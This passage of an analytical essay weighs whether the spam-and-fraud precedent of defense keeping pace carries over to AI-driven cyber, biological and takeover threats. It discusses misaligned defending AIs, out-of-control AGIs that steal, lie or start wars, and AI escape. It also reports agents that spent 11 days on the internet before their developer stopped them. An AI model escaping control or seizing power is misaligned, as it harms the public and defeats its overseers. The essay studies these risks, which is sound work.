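Pilz and colleagues also give reasons leaders might do better than this. Leading developers have raised their spending quickly, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Even when performance is near a ceiling, a defender can run more copies of a model than the attacker can, as Zuckerberg argues. But attackers don't have to pay for training if a developer publishes its model's parameters or a spy steals them.

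The model from Pilz and colleagues may fit spam filtering better than it fits Zuckerberg's use of spam as a precedent. They suggest that a weak language model may already detect most harmful phrases in a content filter, so a better one adds little. This limit on the gains from better AI matters less for Gmail because it has other defenses, such as blacklists and sender authentication. A defender whose only advantage is better AI has much more to lose as its lead narrows.

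In cyber conflict, the lead may depend on more than one company's decisions, since a second developer has already matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos on cyber tests. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that restricting one model delays specific attacks somewhat but does less to delay the general ability. One response is to control access more systematically. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out three approaches (promoting access, managing access and denying it by default) and considers which defenders should get priority.

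### Attacks that bypass every checkpoint

Mail servers and card networks let defenders inspect every message or payment, but defenders have no such checkpoint for a respiratory virus that spreads through the air. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology currently favors offense and that AI may increase the imbalance. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly offense-dominant and cyber conflict as moderately so, though they call these ratings speculative and wrote part of their post with AI.

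The companies that make DNA to order are the nearest equivalent to a card network, since they can check orders for dangerous sequences. Barten and Martin list this screening among the defenses that need no AI. It can't stop someone who gets DNA from a company that doesn't screen, or who makes it themselves.

A lead in general-purpose AI doesn't guarantee a lead in biology. According to Pilz and colleagues, training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. A group far too poor to train a leading chatbot might therefore be able to train a specialized biological model.

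Buterin proposes making infection harder everywhere, much as the Windows firewall did for worms. He estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut airborne transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing by another factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, within his overall range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

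His arithmetic is a bit optimistic for measles. By the usual estimates, one case infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. If transmission fell tenfold, each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, and the outbreak would keep growing. A twentyfold reduction would bring that number below one.

Coverage is the bigger problem. Suppose one person with a new virus would normally infect three others, but half of those infections happen in places without any of Buterin's measures. An 18-fold reduction in the other half would still leave about 1.6 infections per person, so the virus would keep spreading. Like ransomware, it would spread most where people hadn't installed the defenses.

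Buterin thinks a world with superhuman AI could quickly install defenses against biological attack. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He doesn't claim that people would come through a war with the strongest AI unharmed, and the defenses he describes don't cover tiny killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

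### When the defender is the danger

A faulty spam filter loses mail, and CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers, but neither program had aims of its own. An AI system capable enough to track down other AI systems might have them. If it were *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued goals its developers didn't intend, the access it needed for defense would make it dangerous.

Byrnes uses this possibility to argue against the claim that good AI will stop bad AI. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can figure things out and get things done about as well as people can. If nobody has worked out how to control what an AGI is trying to do, he argues, there may be a period when no good AGIs exist to serve as LeCun's AI police. Running several defending AIs is a partial remedy, but they might all have the same fault if their developers trained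 them similarly.

A stronger reply is that many defenses don't need an AI with that much power. Barten and Martin sort defenses into those that need no AI, those that need AI too weak to take over, and those that need AI strong enough to take over. Air filters, software patches and DNA screening don't require anyone to trust a superhuman system. Buterin likewise prefers protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") to hunting down attackers, partly because a powerful AI could use a centralized defense for its own ends.

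Byrnes doubts that hardening will be enough. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defense in some fields, and people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act. An out-of-control AGI can also steal, lie, and start wars or blackouts, while a good one has to work with many people who disagree about what to do. Seth Herd reaches a similar conclusion in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, arguing that setting off explosions is easier than stopping them.

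Legal limits make the police comparison less reassuring. Barten and Martin point out that the people who run a defensive AI would be liable for what it does, so it would have to obey the law:

- A security company's AI has few legal options outside its clients' own systems.
- A police AI can act only in its own territory, and only after somebody has broken a law.
- A military AI that acts abroad might start a war.

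An AI that gained power through legal persuasion and business deals would give the police no grounds to intervene. The law also helps defenders, who can raise money openly, hire staff and get help from the authorities. Lawful police work took down the ransomware group LockBit. But investigators had time to build a case against LockBit, and they might not have enough time to stop an AI that was spreading quickly.

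Deciding how much a defending AI may do without asking is a tradeoff, like setting a classifier's threshold. If people let it shut down other companies' servers in seconds, it can stop a fast attack, but an error or a hidden goal will do far more damage. It may act too late if it has to ask first. Byrnes concludes that preventing out-of-control AGIs may take extreme measures, such as forcibly stopping anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct. He considers such measures unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI so aggressively.

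### Buterin's case for defense

Buterin disputes the premise that the leading AI improves while everyone else makes no progress. He finds it inconsistent that people in *AI 2027* would have cures for cancer and even aging by 2029 but no better defenses. He thinks defense fails mainly if one AI gets very far ahead of all the others.

Buterin is most optimistic about software. He expects that an attacker who alone has a superhuman bug finder will find plenty of bugs at first, but that once everyone has one, developers can find the flaws before they release the code. This resembles the high-investment end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Buterin cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a survey by an AI research tool. Murphy and Stone add that results like Garfinkel and Dafoe's matter only if companies actually invest in defense,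 and many don't.

Buterin wants people to protect themselves from persuasion with AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. LeCun proposed something similar, but Buterin doesn't assume the assistant is as smart as the manipulator. He thinks a slightly weaker one can be enough. He admits that getting everyone to use one quickly would be very hard, and suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and others who make the most important decisions.

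These defenses work only if the leading AI does not control the local authorities that provide physical security, cannot disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, and does not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, Herd says Buterin's approach could work against AGI, but not for long against an AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expects it to gain months or years.

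Buterin expects defense to do well, but his argument doesn't support using spam filters as a precedent. Gmail and Visa were stronger than their attackers, while the defenders Buterin describes are weaker than the leading AI and survive by staying close behind it. He therefore agrees with Zuckerberg that opposing open models has become riskier, but he also wants to slow the development of superintelligent AI. He calls his arguments speculative.

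### Does the offense-defense balance ever change?

Maxwell Tabarrok gives a broader reason for optimism in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who die in wars has fluctuated for six centuries with no clear long-run trend. Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend themselves, so they need a defense against any weapon that others could copy.

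Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, argues that war deaths don't measure the offense-defense balance. Wars can be deadly because defense is strong, as the First World War was. The balance also applies to a particular pair of opponents, so a long-run average is a poor guide to it. Stronger neighbors have wiped out many societies, and it didn't help those societies that the neighbor's advantage was temporary. An AI might likewise need only a brief advantage to take permanent control.

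Tabarrok's explanation may not apply to AI either. O'Keefe gives the example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would need sealed buildings to survive, while the AI, which doesn't breathe, would need no defense against its own weapon.

O'Keefe also observes that the worst wars have become deadlier, though none has killed much more than 1% of humanity. A commenter offers the less alarming explanation that seventeenth-century wars could be just as destructive locally, but the world wars involved much more of the planet at once.

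Military historians would probably reject the claim in its strongest form. NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a constantly shifting balance between offense and defense and says that technology alone doesn't drive the shifts. War on the Rocks notes that attempts to predict such shifts have often failed, which should make people on both sides of this dispute less confident.

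*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* makes an economic argument that shifts in the balance partly correct themselves. In its example, $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, but the navy would pay for any countermeasure that costs less than its carriers are worth. The more a new weapon threatens, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it.

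The approach used against spam, viruses and fraud works if a countermeasure exists, if there is time to deploy it, and if the people who can deploy it bear the losses from attacks. Meta could have afforded to stop far more scam ads, but its users bore most of the losses. Defenders may also run out of time even if AI speeds up both sides. Suppose an intrusion takes ten hours and a person needs two hours to approve a response. If AI makes everything except the approval ten times faster, the intruder finishes in one hour, an hour before the person approves the response.

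### Where the precedents fit best and worst

The table below applies these differences to five threats. The entries are judgments, and they assume that AI keeps improving.

| Threat | Are misses tolerable? | Do examples arrive early? | Does cost deter the attacker? | Is there a chokepoint? | Does the defender have better AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass spam and card fraud using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
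| Criminal break-ins at well-run companies | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Usually |
| Criminal break-ins at neglected organizations | Mostly | Yes | Less than before | No | Rarely |
| Engineered pathogens | No | Hardly any | No | Partly | Perhaps, with limited benefit |
| A leading AI system that escapes control | No | A few | Only if it has much to lose | Only at its developer | No |

The precedents fit best where AI does more of what criminals already did. A spammer who uses AI to write better messages still needs a mail server to deliver them, and a thief who uses AI still needs a bank to approve the payment. Personalized scams are a harder case, because one success can pay for thousands of attempts and the victim makes the payment herself.

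The comparison partly holds for computer break-ins. Defenders have many past attacks to learn from, and software makers can release a fix to all their customers at once. But where nobody installs the fixes, the history of ransomware is a better guide to how well defense will work than Gmail's record against spam.

Engineered pathogens fit the precedents badly in nearly every respect. Defense against them may still be possible, but the case for it depends on air filters, testing and vaccines, and we can learn almost nothing about those from the history of spam filtering.

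The comparison is weakest for a leading AI system that escapes control, because the historical argument assumes that the defender has the stronger AI. The main place to stop such a system is the developer's own computers, where staff can inspect its actions and cut its connections. In July 2026, OpenAI controlled those computers, but its agents still spent 11 days on the internet before the company stopped them.
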